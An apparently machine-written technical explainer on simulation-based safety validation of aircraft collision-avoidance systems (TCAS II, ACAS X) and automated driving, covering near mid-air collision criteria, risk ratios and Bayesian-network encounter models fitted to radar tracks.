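# Safety validation of learned controllers against learned models of other agents

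## The controller, the other agents and the simulated test

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system fails rarely enough to enter service. For software that keeps aircraft or cars from hitting one another, much of that evidence comes from simulation. Engineers connect the software to a simulated world with other aircraft or road users, run a very large number of close approaches and count the ones that end badly. The software under test is the *controller*, which chooses manoeuvres for a vehicle or issues instructions to a pilot. A *counterpart* is another aircraft, vehicle or person whose behaviour the controller has to handle (aviation papers usually say "intruder"), and an *encounter* is the short episode in which the two come close.

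Such a simulation can run the same controller code that will later fly or drive, but it has to use a model in place of the people the controller will encounter. Engineers now mostly build that model by fitting it to radar tracks or recorded traffic. Strictly speaking, the resulting failure rate applies only to encounters with the model. How close it is to the failure rate in real airspace or on real roads depends on how well the model covers what people do there, including rare or malicious behaviour.

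### Why service experience is not enough

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to measure the controller's safety simply by installing it and watching. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly somewhat more than 75 million hours a year, so at that rate the entire fleet would average one collision every eight or nine years. A trial fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 2,000 years to reach 650 million hours, and a single collision in that time would still give a very imprecise estimate of the rate.

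The rate also depends on the whole system of airspace design, air traffic control, pilots and equipment. Collision avoidance is the last layer and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible impact, so even a bad controller could go a year in service without incident if nothing challenged it. Simulation avoids this problem by starting each test when the earlier layers have already failed and two aircraft are close.

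### One test, step by step

A test of an airliner's controller runs roughly as follows.

1. The simulator draws an encounter from an *encounter model*, a probability distribution over encounters that engineers have fitted to recorded tracks. The draw fixes where both aircraft start, how fast they fly, whether they are climbing or descending, and how they would manoeuvre if nobody intervened.
2. Simulated sensors measure the counterpart's position, with realistic errors, and pass the measurements to the controller.
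3. The controller runs, typically once per simulated second, and issues an *advisory* or none. A traffic advisory only warns the pilot. A resolution advisory orders a manoeuvre, such as a climb.
4. A model of the pilot turns the advisory into motion after some delay. Both aircraft move forward by one time step, and the counterpart may or may not respond to what the other aircraft is doing.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the aircraft have passed each other. The simulator records the miss distance and whether the encounter produced a near mid-air collision (NMAC), meaning that the aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time.

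The simulator then draws another encounter. If *k* of *N* encounters end in an NMAC, the estimated probability of an NMAC is *k*/*N*. Estimating a probability from repeated random trials is called Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts commonly rerun the same encounters with the controller switched off, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the risk ratio.

According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation, both collision-avoidance systems now approved for airliners in Europe are deterministic, meaning that identical inputs produce identical outputs. All the randomness in the test therefore comes from the models of the encounter, the sensor errors and the pilot.

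### TCAS II: rules that engineers wrote

The older of those two systems is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which entered operation in 1990 and now flies on at least 25,000 aircraft. It finds nearby traffic by interrogating other aircraft's radio transponders. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how it then chooses an advisory. The logic extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small, it calculates how much separation a standard climb and a standard descent would each give, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation.

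Katz and colleagues give an example where 400 ft of vertical separation is enough and down is the better direction. TCAS compares four advisories: limit the climb to 500 ft per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500 ft per minute, and descend at 2,500 ft per minute. Descending at 1,500 ft per minute is the mildest advisory that achieves 400 ft, so the pilot hears "descend". Many other rules deal with noisy sensors and with strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory already given.

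Each projection in this scheme assumes a single future. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control and also descended, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The installed version of TCAS could not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other in altitude. EUROCONTROL counts eight more occurrences of this kind in European airspace over the next five years. Version 7.1 later fixed that flaw, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argued that making the logic robust in general would require a different design.

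### ACAS X: a table computed from a model

That design is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded since 2009. It replaces most of the rules with a large table that holds a score for every available advisory in each situation. The system issues the advisory with the best score, and "no advisory" is one of the options.

The scores come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone must act repeatedly under uncertainty. It has four ingredients:

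- *States.* For vertical advisories these are combinations of five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.
- *Actions*, which are the advisories.
- *A transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state. Here the counterpart accelerates at random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot's delay is random as well.
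- *Rewards and penalties.* Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reported some illustrative weights from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA: −1 for an NMAC, −0.01 for an alert, and +0.0001 for being clear of conflict.

Those weights reflect a chosen balance between safety and nuisance. With them, and ignoring other costs, an alert is worth issuing when it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

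Dynamic programming then fills the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision, where the outcome of every state is already known. For a state *s* and an action *a* the score is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *R* is the immediate reward or penalty, *T* is the transition probability, the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, and the maximum picks the best action *a′* available there. So the score of "climb" now already contains the best use of every later second. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that an early version, with as many as 10 million states, took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer.

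The computation produced behaviour that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action can be to wait, because a few seconds later it will be clearer which one will end up higher.

The system cannot measure the state exactly in flight, so it keeps a set of possible states *s*ᵢ with weights *b*(*s*ᵢ) that reflect the sensor errors. It chooses the action with the largest weighted score Σ *b*(*s*ᵢ) *Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*). Suppose "descend" scores −0.1 if the counterpart is above and −0.8 if it is below, while waiting scores −0.25 either way. If the weight on "above" is 70%, descending averages −0.31 and the system waits. At 90%, descending averages −0.17 and the system tells the pilot to descend. The system also applies penalties, computed on board, to enforce rules the table leaves out, such as a ban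 on descending near the ground.

A controller built like this is not optimised for situations that its model leaves out. In simulations of the 2012 prototype, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall but over a third more during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the increase to the optimisation model, which did not explicitly represent such approaches.

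ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, succeeds TCAS II, and operators have been allowed to use it in European airspace since March 2025. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and adds left and right turns to the vertical advisories. ACAS Xr, for rotorcraft, is not yet available.

### Which of these controllers is learned

TCAS II is not learned in any sense. The ACAS X table is not learned from data either, although people sometimes describe it that way. A computer optimised it against a probabilistic model that engineers specified. Recorded behaviour influenced the logic indirectly, through tuning. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months in which the developers alternated between scoring the logic in simulation and adjusting it, and many of the simulated encounters came from models fitted to radar data. If developers use the same encounter model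 for tuning and for the final assessment, a gap in that model can distort the tuning and then go undetected in the assessment.

Learning in the ordinary sense is used to shrink the table. The ACAS Xu table for turns has 120 million grid points with five scores each and takes up over 2 GB, which is too much for older avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network with 2.4 MB of parameters to reproduce the scores. With ordinary training, which penalises all errors alike, the network matched the table's advisory in only 72–74% of the states where the table advised a turn, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. Penalising errors more heavily when they were likely to change the choice of advisory raised this to 90–94%.

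The single network was slow, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones. Over 10 million simulated encounters the final set had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. If every encounter counted equally, the difference is about twenty events, which is little evidence that either is safer.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, a preprint by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), reports a much less favourable state-by-state comparison of five small networks of this type with the certified tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the table says "clear of conflict" but in only 57–70% of those that need a manoeuvre. Part of the gap from the 2018 figures may come from what each team compared. The 90–94% figure is for the one large network, tested on the table it was trained to copy, whereas the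 2026 test used small networks and tables with several times as many grid points. Still, agreement averaged over all states is a poor guide, because the easy states dominate the average. A network can also agree closely with the table and still have a high failure rate in simulated encounters, or the reverse. Boniol and colleagues propose an exact compression that needs no learning. The networks have also become a standard test case for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do.

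Automated driving is the other running example, and the learned part is much larger there. Driving software turns camera, radar and laser measurements into steering, braking and acceleration. In modern systems, neural networks do much of that work, and developers train them on recorded driving, simulated driving or both. Testers can check an ACAS Xu network against a table, but no such table exists for a car joining a busy roundabout. They have to judge the driving software by what happens when they put it into simulated traffic.

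### Where the counterpart's behaviour comes from

A probability distribution over behaviour assigns a probability to each thing a counterpart might do next, given its situation. An aircraft in level flight will most likely stay level for the next second, but it may begin a gentle climb, and very occasionally it will dive. The probability of a whole encounter is the probability of the starting situation multiplied by the probabilities of the successive moves. A simulator can generate any number of new encounters by drawing a starting situation and then each move in turn. Encounter models in aviation usually do this with Bayesian networks, which represent how each variable depends on others. The distribution assumed to describe normal operation is called the *nominal distribution*. Sampling from it will never produce a manoeuvre to which it assigns probability zero, however many tests are run.

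A *recorded* counterpart repeats a track that somebody flew or drove. The ACAS X developers replayed radar data from more than 100,000 real encounters, all of which had set off TCAS alerts. The supply of recorded tracks is finite, and they contain too few near collisions to estimate their rate well. A *sampled* counterpart follows a track drawn from a fitted distribution, so the supply is unlimited, but the realism depends on how well the distribution fits. Both kinds can fail to respond to the controller because their tracks are fixed before the test begins. A *reactive* counterpart chooses its next move based on what the vehicle under test has just done.

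For aircraft, a fixed track is often a tolerable approximation of the other aircraft's behavior, since two crews may not see each other until late. In the example encounters that Julian and colleagues plot, the other aircraft keeps to its own flight path. The main exception to this approximation is when the other aircraft has its own collision-avoidance system. When one system selects a climb, it sends the other a message not to climb, and a simulation has to reproduce this exchange.

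On the road, the approximation fails almost at once. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the recorded car behind keeps its old speed and hits it, and the simulator logs a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided by braking. The simulator can also miss a crash, when a recorded car leaves a gap that its driver had opened for somebody else. A driving test therefore needs a model of how people respond to a vehicle that was not in the recording.

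## Choosing the failure to count and the rate to report

To calculate a failure rate from a simulation, evaluators have to decide which events count as failures and what to divide their number by. These choices can change the published rate by a factor of ten, even if the controller stays the same.

### The near mid-air collision

Aircraft simulations count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as failures, rather than collisions. An NMAC occurs when the centre of one aircraft comes within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of the centre of another, and so enters a cylinder 1,000 ft across and 200 ft high around it.

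There are two practical reasons to count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rather than actual collisions. An NMAC depends only on the distance between two points, so the simulator can treat each aircraft as a point mass, an object with a position and a speed but no shape, as Katz and colleagues point out. Detecting a collision would require modeling the aircraft's shapes and attitudes as they pass. NMACs are also much more common than collisions, so the same number of simulated encounters gives a steadier estimate.

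The dimensions are a convention. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace them to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. People who worked on the system at the time told them that the dimensions were based mainly on the size of the aircraft that would carry TCAS, and less on the coarse steps in which altimeters report height. American incident reporting uses a different definition, any approach within 500 ft, so a count of pilot-reported near misses and a simulated NMAC rate measure different things.

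Most NMACs are not collisions. Katz and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC is a collision below 0.1, and Weinert and colleagues report that the aviation community has generally assumed at least ten NMACs for every collision. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If each aircraft is treated as a box 100 ft wide and 30 ft high, two aircraft collide when their centres pass within 100 ft sideways and 30 ft vertically, a window of 200 by 60 ft. The window for an NMAC is 1,000 by 200 ft, so if passes are spread evenly over it, 6% of them are collisions.

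Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) may not be spread evenly within the cylinder that defines them, and the controller changes their distribution by pushing aircraft apart vertically. The remaining NMACs could lie mostly near the edge of the cylinder or mostly near its centre, so halving the number of NMACs does not necessarily halve the number of collisions.

The standard cylinder is far too big for small drones. Many low-flying drones have wingspans of 15 ft or less, and by the same calculation two boxes 15 ft wide and 3 ft high would collide in only about one in 1,100 NMACs. Weinert and colleagues argue that the standard volume overstates the collision risk between drones and is unsuitable for judging whether a system alerts too often, because it would count many passes that were never dangerous as failures. For drones with wingspans up to 25 ft, they kept the historical limit of one collision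 in ten and looked for the smallest volumes that satisfy it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls these volumes candidates in the notes to *sNMAC-Initial*, the code that supported the study, and leaves the final definition to be informed by the needs of the FAA and the standards bodies.

### The risk ratio and its two parts

A count of NMACs means little until there is something to compare it with. The risk ratio supplies the comparison, and aviation has accepted it internationally as a safety measure:

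risk ratio = *P*(NMAC | encounter, with system) / *P*(NMAC | encounter, without system)

A value below 1 means that the system reduces the number of NMACs. The total combines two kinds of failure, which *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports separately. An *unresolved* NMAC happens both with and without the system, so the system failed to prevent it. An *induced* NMAC happens only with the system, so the system caused it.

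Suppose analysts simulate one million encounters twice, first with the controller off and then with it on. In the first run, 2,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In the second, 120 do, including 20 that were safe in the first run.

| | NMAC with the system | No NMAC with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC without the system | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| No NMAC without the system | 20 | 997,980 | 998,000 |
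| Total | 120 | 999,880 | 1,000,000 |

The risk ratio is 120/2,000 = 0.06. The unresolved part is 100/2,000 = 0.05 and the induced part is 20/2,000 = 0.01. Both parts have the same denominator so that they add up to the risk ratio. The chance that the controller turns a safe encounter into a dangerous one differs from the induced part because its denominator is the 998,000 safe encounters. That chance is 20/998,000, or about one in 50,000.

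Analysts can fill in the table only if they run the same encounters under both conditions. If they drew a separate random sample for each condition, they could still estimate the total of 0.06, but not how much of it the controller caused.

The split matters because 0.06 could also consist of 0.01 unresolved and 0.05 induced. The number of NMACs would be the same, but most of the people in danger would have been safe without the equipment. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that induced NMACs typically receive more attention than unresolved ones. There are also some unresolved NMACs that no controller could prevent. In the simplified ACAS X policy that Katz and colleagues plot, neither a climb nor a descent would work in a region just before impact, and the best action is to issue no advisory.

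Some modelling errors cancel in a ratio. If an encounter model produces twice as many NMACs of every kind as it should, the numerator and the denominator both double. An error in the mix of encounters does not cancel, because TCAS performs worse against an aircraft that is changing altitude than against one in level flight. Sudden vertical manoeuvres disrupt its estimate of the other aircraft's height. Espindle and colleagues found that 60–75% of aircraft were in level flight in encounters from an American model, depending on altitude, compared with 35–55% in a European one. They give this as one reason why the same TCAS software had a higher risk ratio in the European model.

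### From a ratio to a rate per flight hour

A risk ratio describes how much a system helps once an encounter has begun. To find out how often an NMAC will happen, analysts need two more factors:

NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × *P*(NMAC | encounter, without system) × risk ratio

In the example the last two factors are 0.002 and 0.06. Espindle and colleagues give an American encounter rate of 0.0163 per flight hour, or one encounter every 61 hours. The product of the three is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ NMACs per flight hour, or one in roughly 510,000 hours. With the European encounter rate of 0.0023 per hour, the same controller has one NMAC in about 3.6 million hours.

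The encounter rate looks like the least certain of the three factors. The American and European rates differ sevenfold, while the two models give nearly the same probability of an NMAC in an encounter without TCAS (0.0030 and 0.0028). The American rate is based on 393,077 encounters in 24 million flight hours, so sampling error does not explain the gap. Some of the difference is real. Espindle and colleagues estimate that traffic in the American data was about three times as dense, and American rules let airline pilots in clear weather take over separation from ground controllers, keep clear of other traffic by sight, and fly closer to it. But the two teams also processed their radar data differently, and the European data came from southern England and France and included a larger share of traffic near airports.

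A single average is also a poor estimate of any particular operator's rate. About half of the American flight hours were in Class A airspace, the high-altitude layer where every flight is under air traffic control, but only 1% of the encounters were, so an hour there had about a hundredth as many encounters as an hour elsewhere. Espindle and colleagues therefore expect a much lower NMAC rate for jets flying between major airports than for other traffic under instrument flight rules.

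The encounter rate and the NMAC probability also have to come from the same definition of an encounter. A looser definition admits more harmless passes, which raises the rate and lowers the probability, so their product should stay about the same. If an analyst takes the rate from one definition and the probability from another, the product will be wrong. *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling* (Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes such a case, involving the reversal flaw exposed at Überlingen.

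EUROCONTROL had studied eight such events, with average miss distances of 223 ft vertically and 4,860 ft horizontally. To estimate how often one would become an NMAC, its analysts assumed that misses were spread evenly over a rectangle with those dimensions. The NMAC criteria cover 100 by 500 ft of that rectangle, which gives a probability of 0.046. But misses spread evenly over a rectangle average half its height and half its width, so the rectangle must be twice as large in each dimension to match the observed averages. This lowers the probability to 0.012. Kuchar and colleagues considered another reading, in which the small rectangle defines what counts as an event. Under that reading, 0.046 is right, but only two of the eight events qualify, so the event rate falls by a factor of four rather than the probability.

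They also doubted the assumption of an even spread. Among 133 close encounters recorded by American radars, 3.8% came within 500 ft horizontally, whereas an even spread would give 10.3%. Combining the two corrections, they judged the original risk estimate at least eight times too high. That figure is provisional because the radar encounters were ordinary ones, not cases of the flaw, and the memo still assumed an even spread vertically. If the flaw tends to bring aircraft to the same height, the overestimate is smaller. The memo also listed the one-in-ten collision fraction among the assumptions to re-examine.

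That fraction converts NMACs to collisions in the last step, and a rough check suggests how uncertain the resulting collision rate is. Without TCAS, the American figures give 0.0163 × 0.0030, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵ NMACs per flight hour. If one in ten NMACs were a collision, there would be about one collision every 200,000 hours. Katz and colleagues put the actual rate for American general aviation, where few aircraft carry collision-avoidance equipment, at about one in 4 million hours. The populations differ, since the model covers only encounters with at least one aircraft under air traffic control. One in ten is also an upper limit. Even so, a gap of about twentyfold is a good reason to trust the ratio more than the hourly rate.

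### Crashes per mile and time to collision

Analysts can simulate an airliner without TCAS because the crew can still fly it. A driverless car cannot drive without its software, so the usual measure for automated driving is crashes per mile, compared with the rate for human drivers.

This human benchmark is hard to construct. The human drivers have to be on similar roads in similar weather, since the risk per mile differs between motorways and city streets. The two counts also have to include the same kinds of crashes, but a company may log every scraped bumper in its fleet, while ordinary drivers leave many minor collisions unreported. Analysts also have to decide whether the standard is the average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, or a careful driver. They could put a simulated human driver in the same tests and calculate something like a risk ratio, but the baseline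 would then depend on a second learned model.

Measuring crashes per mile on the road also takes a very long time. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that a convincing demonstration of safety needs hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions.

Their own simulations use a continuous margin. Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on as they are. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. The score *f*(*X*) for a simulated drive *X* is the smallest value reached at any point, and a failure is a drive whose score falls to a chosen threshold γ or below. The quantity to estimate is

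*p*_γ = *P*₀(*f*(*X*) ≤ γ)

where *P*₀ is the nominal distribution of traffic behaviour. The result is a probability per simulated scenario. Turning it into a rate per mile would require knowing how often the scenario comes up in a mile of driving, which is the same difficulty as the encounter rate in aviation.

A margin gives some information about how close each run came to failing, whereas a comfortable pass and a miss by a few centimetres are both successes in a crash count. However, the threshold is a matter of judgement, and the margin can miss a danger altogether. For example, a car one metre behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision.

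Espindle and colleagues find the most dangerous moment of an encounter using the quantity max(*d*/5, *h*), where *d* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and *h* is the vertical distance. An NMAC occurs when this margin falls below a threshold of 100 ft.

Crash counts and margins also don't show who was at fault. O'Kelly and colleagues note that any driving policy can end up in a crash caused by another driver, and that deciding which crashes to excuse involves subjective judgements about fault. They count every dangerous event, whoever caused it. This makes the rate clear, but a car could score badly simply because the simulated drivers around it are reckless.

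### What a safety rate leaves out

A collision-avoidance system could lower its risk ratio by ordering a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft came anywhere near. This might look excellent in a simulation where the model pilot always obeys, but real crews would soon learn to distrust the system and might ignore it. In simulations by Espindle and colleagues, when one of two TCAS-equipped aircraft ignored its advisories, the unresolved risk rose more than fourfold and the induced risk about fourteenfold.

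Developers therefore report other measures beside the risk ratio. Holland and colleagues describe the main ones for ACAS X:

- *Alert rate* is the frequency of alerts, above all in encounters that were never dangerous. More than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts in the American data came during normal operations, and about half came when two aircraft were passing with a planned 500 ft of vertical separation.
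- *Disruptive alerts* order a climb or a descent that changes what the aircraft is doing. An instruction to level off is less disruptive, because the crew often meant to level off anyway.
- *Reversals* change the direction of an advisory already given, from climb to descend or the other way round. They can save an encounter that is going wrong, but pilots find them surprising and may hesitate to follow them.
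- *Altitude crossings* send an aircraft through the other one's altitude before the two pass. This is occasionally the safest course, but it means climbing towards an aircraft above or descending towards one below.

The tuning of ACAS X shows how far these measures can diverge from the safety figure. Holland and colleagues evaluated nine successive versions of the logic, and every one had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS. But the first version had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more altitude crossings, and in one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The overall alert rate did not reveal these problems either, since the first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but issued more disruptive climbs and descents.

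The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the ninth version, reversals were about two-thirds less frequent than with TCAS, and crossings were 53% less frequent. One measure was slightly worse. The system strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it issued a mild instruction first and escalated only if that was not enough.

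These alert figures probably overstate how much ACAS X reduces alerts compared with TCAS. Holland and colleagues calculated the risk ratio from encounters sampled from a model, but they measured alerts mainly on recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Those recordings exclude any encounter where TCAS did not alert but ACAS X would have. Holland and colleagues also modeled particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, which could reveal some of the missing alerts, but only for the procedures they modeled.

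## Learning a model of aircraft encounters from radar tracks

Recorded encounters include too few near collisions to give a reliable risk ratio. *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) estimates that detecting a change of a fraction of a percent in the ratio would take about 1,000 mid-air collisions. Engineers therefore have to learn an encounter model from radar tracks of flights that nearly all ended safely.

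The current American and European models share a design from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the whole procedure, starting with raw radar returns.

### From radar returns to encounters

A US Air Force squadron gathers live feeds from civil and military radars across the country. Kochenderfer and colleagues took nine months of data from more than 120 of these radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. Radars near airports measure an aircraft's position roughly every 5 seconds, and long-range radars every 10 to 12 seconds. The aircraft's transponder reports a four-digit code and the altitude, rounded to 100 ft. Software joins successive measurements into tracks and merges tracks of the same aircraft from different radars.

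A second program searches for pairs of tracks that are already close together, or soon will be if both aircraft keep their current velocities. Its thresholds are looser versions of the ones TCAS uses to declare a threat. An assessment with this model may therefore miss alerts that a new controller issues in situations TCAS would ignore.

The coarse search found 5.16 million pairs of aircraft. Stricter tests of closeness and data quality left 943,386. Removing pairs in which both pilots were flying by sight without air traffic control services, which a separate model covers, left 599,794. The team then discarded 125,003 formation flights, 51,984 encounters in airspace reserved for special uses, and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways, which left 411,867 encounters. These exclusions keep aircraft that fly close together on purpose out of the model, but they also remove situations that a controller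 will face in service. For example, the extra alerts that the ACAS X prototype issued on parallel approaches would rarely occur in encounters from this model.

Radar measurements are noisy, so the team deleted points that implied a ground speed above 800 knots, a turn faster than 10 degrees per second or a vertical rate above 5,000 ft per minute. They then replaced each measurement with a weighted average of its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 5 seconds for horizontal position and 15 seconds for altitude, and interpolated to one position per second. Altitude needs more smoothing because it is reported in 100 ft steps. This cleaning affects real extremes as well as radar errors. If an aircraft really dived at 6,000 ft per minute, the points that showed it were deleted, and the averaging makes a sharp manoeuvre of a few seconds look gentler than it was.

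### Sixteen variables, sorted into bins

Each encounter runs from 40 seconds before the closest approach, when the horizontal distance between the aircraft is smallest, to 10 seconds after. Sixteen variables describe each encounter, and the team sorted each variable's values into bins.

| Variable | Bins |
|---|---|
| Altitude layer | 5, from 1,000 ft above the ground to above 29,000 ft |
| Airspace class | 4: classes B, C and D (around airports) and "other" |
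| Type of each aircraft, judged by its transponder code | 2 |
| Airspeed of each aircraft | 6 |
| Acceleration of each aircraft | 5 |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | 9 |
| Turn rate of each aircraft | 9 |
| Angle between the two headings at closest approach | 12 |
| Bearing of the second aircraft at closest approach | 2: ahead or behind |
| Horizontal miss distance | 4, the smallest being 0 to 0.1 nautical miles |
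| Vertical miss distance | 10, the smallest being 0 to 100 ft |

Multiplying these numbers together, counting the paired variables twice, gives about 450 billion combinations, or roughly a million for every recorded encounter. A table with one count per combination would be almost entirely zeros.

### A network for the initial situation

Any joint probability can be split into a chain of conditional ones. For three variables,

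*P*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *P*(*a*) · *P*(*b* | *a*) · *P*(*c* | *a*, *b*)

This is exact and saves nothing by itself. The saving comes from leaving out conditions that make little difference. If *a* hardly matters to *c* once *b* is known, *P*(*c* | *b*) can replace the last term. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these choices, with one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. The variables with arrows into *x*ᵢ are its parents, written πᵢ, and the arrows must not form a loop. The probability of a complete set of values is then

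*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁ | π₁) · *P*(*x*₂ | π₂) · … · *P*(*x*ₙ | πₙ)

In the encounter model, the only parent of airspace class is the altitude layer. The parents of horizontal miss distance are the altitude layer and the vertical miss distance.

Each node has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. To fill in a row, Kochenderfer and colleagues counted how often each value occurred in the recordings, added 1 to every count and divided by the new total. In a row with *r* possible values and *N* observations, of which *N*ₖ had the value *k*,

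*P*(*k*) = (*N*ₖ + 1) / (*N* + *r*)

The added 1 is a prior under which every way of dividing the probability among the *r* values is equally likely before any data arrive.

Suppose each of 1,000 recordings shows whether one aircraft was low or high, level or changing altitude, and flying straight or turning. The counts below are invented.

| Altitude | Vertical motion | Straight | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
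| Low | Level | 400 | 80 |
| Low | Changing | 240 | 80 |
| High | Level | 171 | 9 |
| High | Changing | 20 | 0 |

In this model, vertical motion depends on altitude, and turning depends on both. The probability of being high is 201/1,002, and the probability that a high aircraft is changing altitude is 21/202. None of the 20 aircraft in the last row was turning, so without the prior, the probability of a turn there is 0/20, and the simulation never produces a high aircraft that turns while changing altitude. With the prior, the probability of a turn is 1/22, or 4.5%, and such an aircraft appears in about one encounter in 1,050.

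So the combination is now possible, but the 4.5% comes from the prior and the number of aircraft in the row. With 2,000 aircraft in that row and no turns, the probability would be 1/2,002. In a row with no data, every value gets the same probability, so such a row in a table for vertical rate would give level flight and a descent faster than 3,000 ft per minute a probability of 1/9 each.

The real counts show the same effect. Between 18,000 and 29,000 ft, all 7,718 encounters were in "other" airspace, because classes B, C and D do not reach that high. The added counts still put three in every 7,722 simulated encounters at that altitude into one of those classes. The prior adds the same count to a combination that is impossible as to one that is possible but did not occur in the nine months of data.

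### Choosing the arrows

The arrows can affect the probability of a rare combination more than the prior does. If the modeller in the example leaves out the arrow from altitude to turning, low and high aircraft share the same rows. Of the 340 aircraft that were changing altitude, 80 were turning, so the probability of a turn in a high climb or descent rises from 4.5% to 24%.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared candidate networks with a score that is proportional to the probability of the recorded data under each network, averaged over all the values its tables could contain. If all networks are equally plausible beforehand and the prior is again 1 per cell, a row with counts *N*₁ to *N*ᵣ contributes

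(*r* − 1)! · *N*₁! · *N*₂! · … · *N*ᵣ! / (*N* + *r* − 1)!

The score is the product of these contributions over all rows of all tables.

Suppose there are 10 low and 10 high aircraft, and the question is whether vertical motion needs an arrow from altitude. If 5 of the low aircraft and all 10 of the high ones were level, separate rows for low and high aircraft score 1/2,772 × 1/11 = 1/30,492. A single shared row, with 15 level and 5 not, scores 1/325,584, so including the arrow is better by about 11 to 1. If instead 5 low and 6 high aircraft were level, separate rows score 1/6,403,320 and a shared row scores 1/3,527,160, so leaving the arrow out is better. An extra row has to improve the fit enough to make up for the added complexity. In the example with 1,000 aircraft, the arrow from altitude to turning passes this test by more than a thousand to one.

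Sixteen variables give far too many possible networks to try them all, so the team searched heuristically and allowed at most five parents per variable. They also fixed the order of the variables, with airspace first, then aircraft types, motion, and geometry at closest approach. The best network they found had 41 arrows and 24,751 free probabilities. Its logarithmic score was about −6.76 million, compared with −7.26 million for a network with no arrows and 83 free probabilities.

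This score weights every encounter equally, however dangerous it was. A link between two variables that matters only in a few hundred very close encounters adds little to the total over all 411,867 encounters, so the best-scoring network may leave it out.

### From one second to the next

The first network gives both aircraft their initial speeds, vertical rates and turn rates. A second one, a *dynamic* Bayesian network, then updates the vertical rates and turn rates every second, while each aircraft's acceleration along its path stays constant. Its nodes stand in two columns, one for the present second and one for the next, and the arrows into the second column determine what happens next. If *s*ₜ is the state of both aircraft at second *t*, the probability of a whole sequence is

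*P*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₜ) = *P*(*s*₀) · *P*(*s*₁ | *s*₀) · … · *P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁)

Each encounter supplies 49 one-second transitions, so the tables contain counts from about 20 million transitions. The best candidate had 7,200 free probabilities. A version that also accounted for airspeed had 43,200 and scored worse than a very simple network with 288.

Earlier models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension during an encounter. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) reports that real aircraft often made several. The dynamic network can reproduce this, but it has no memory beyond the present second. It does not represent the altitude air traffic control has assigned, so a simulated aircraft climbing towards that altitude may continue through it.

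### Building the two flight paths

To generate an encounter, the simulator works through the networks in the direction of the arrows.

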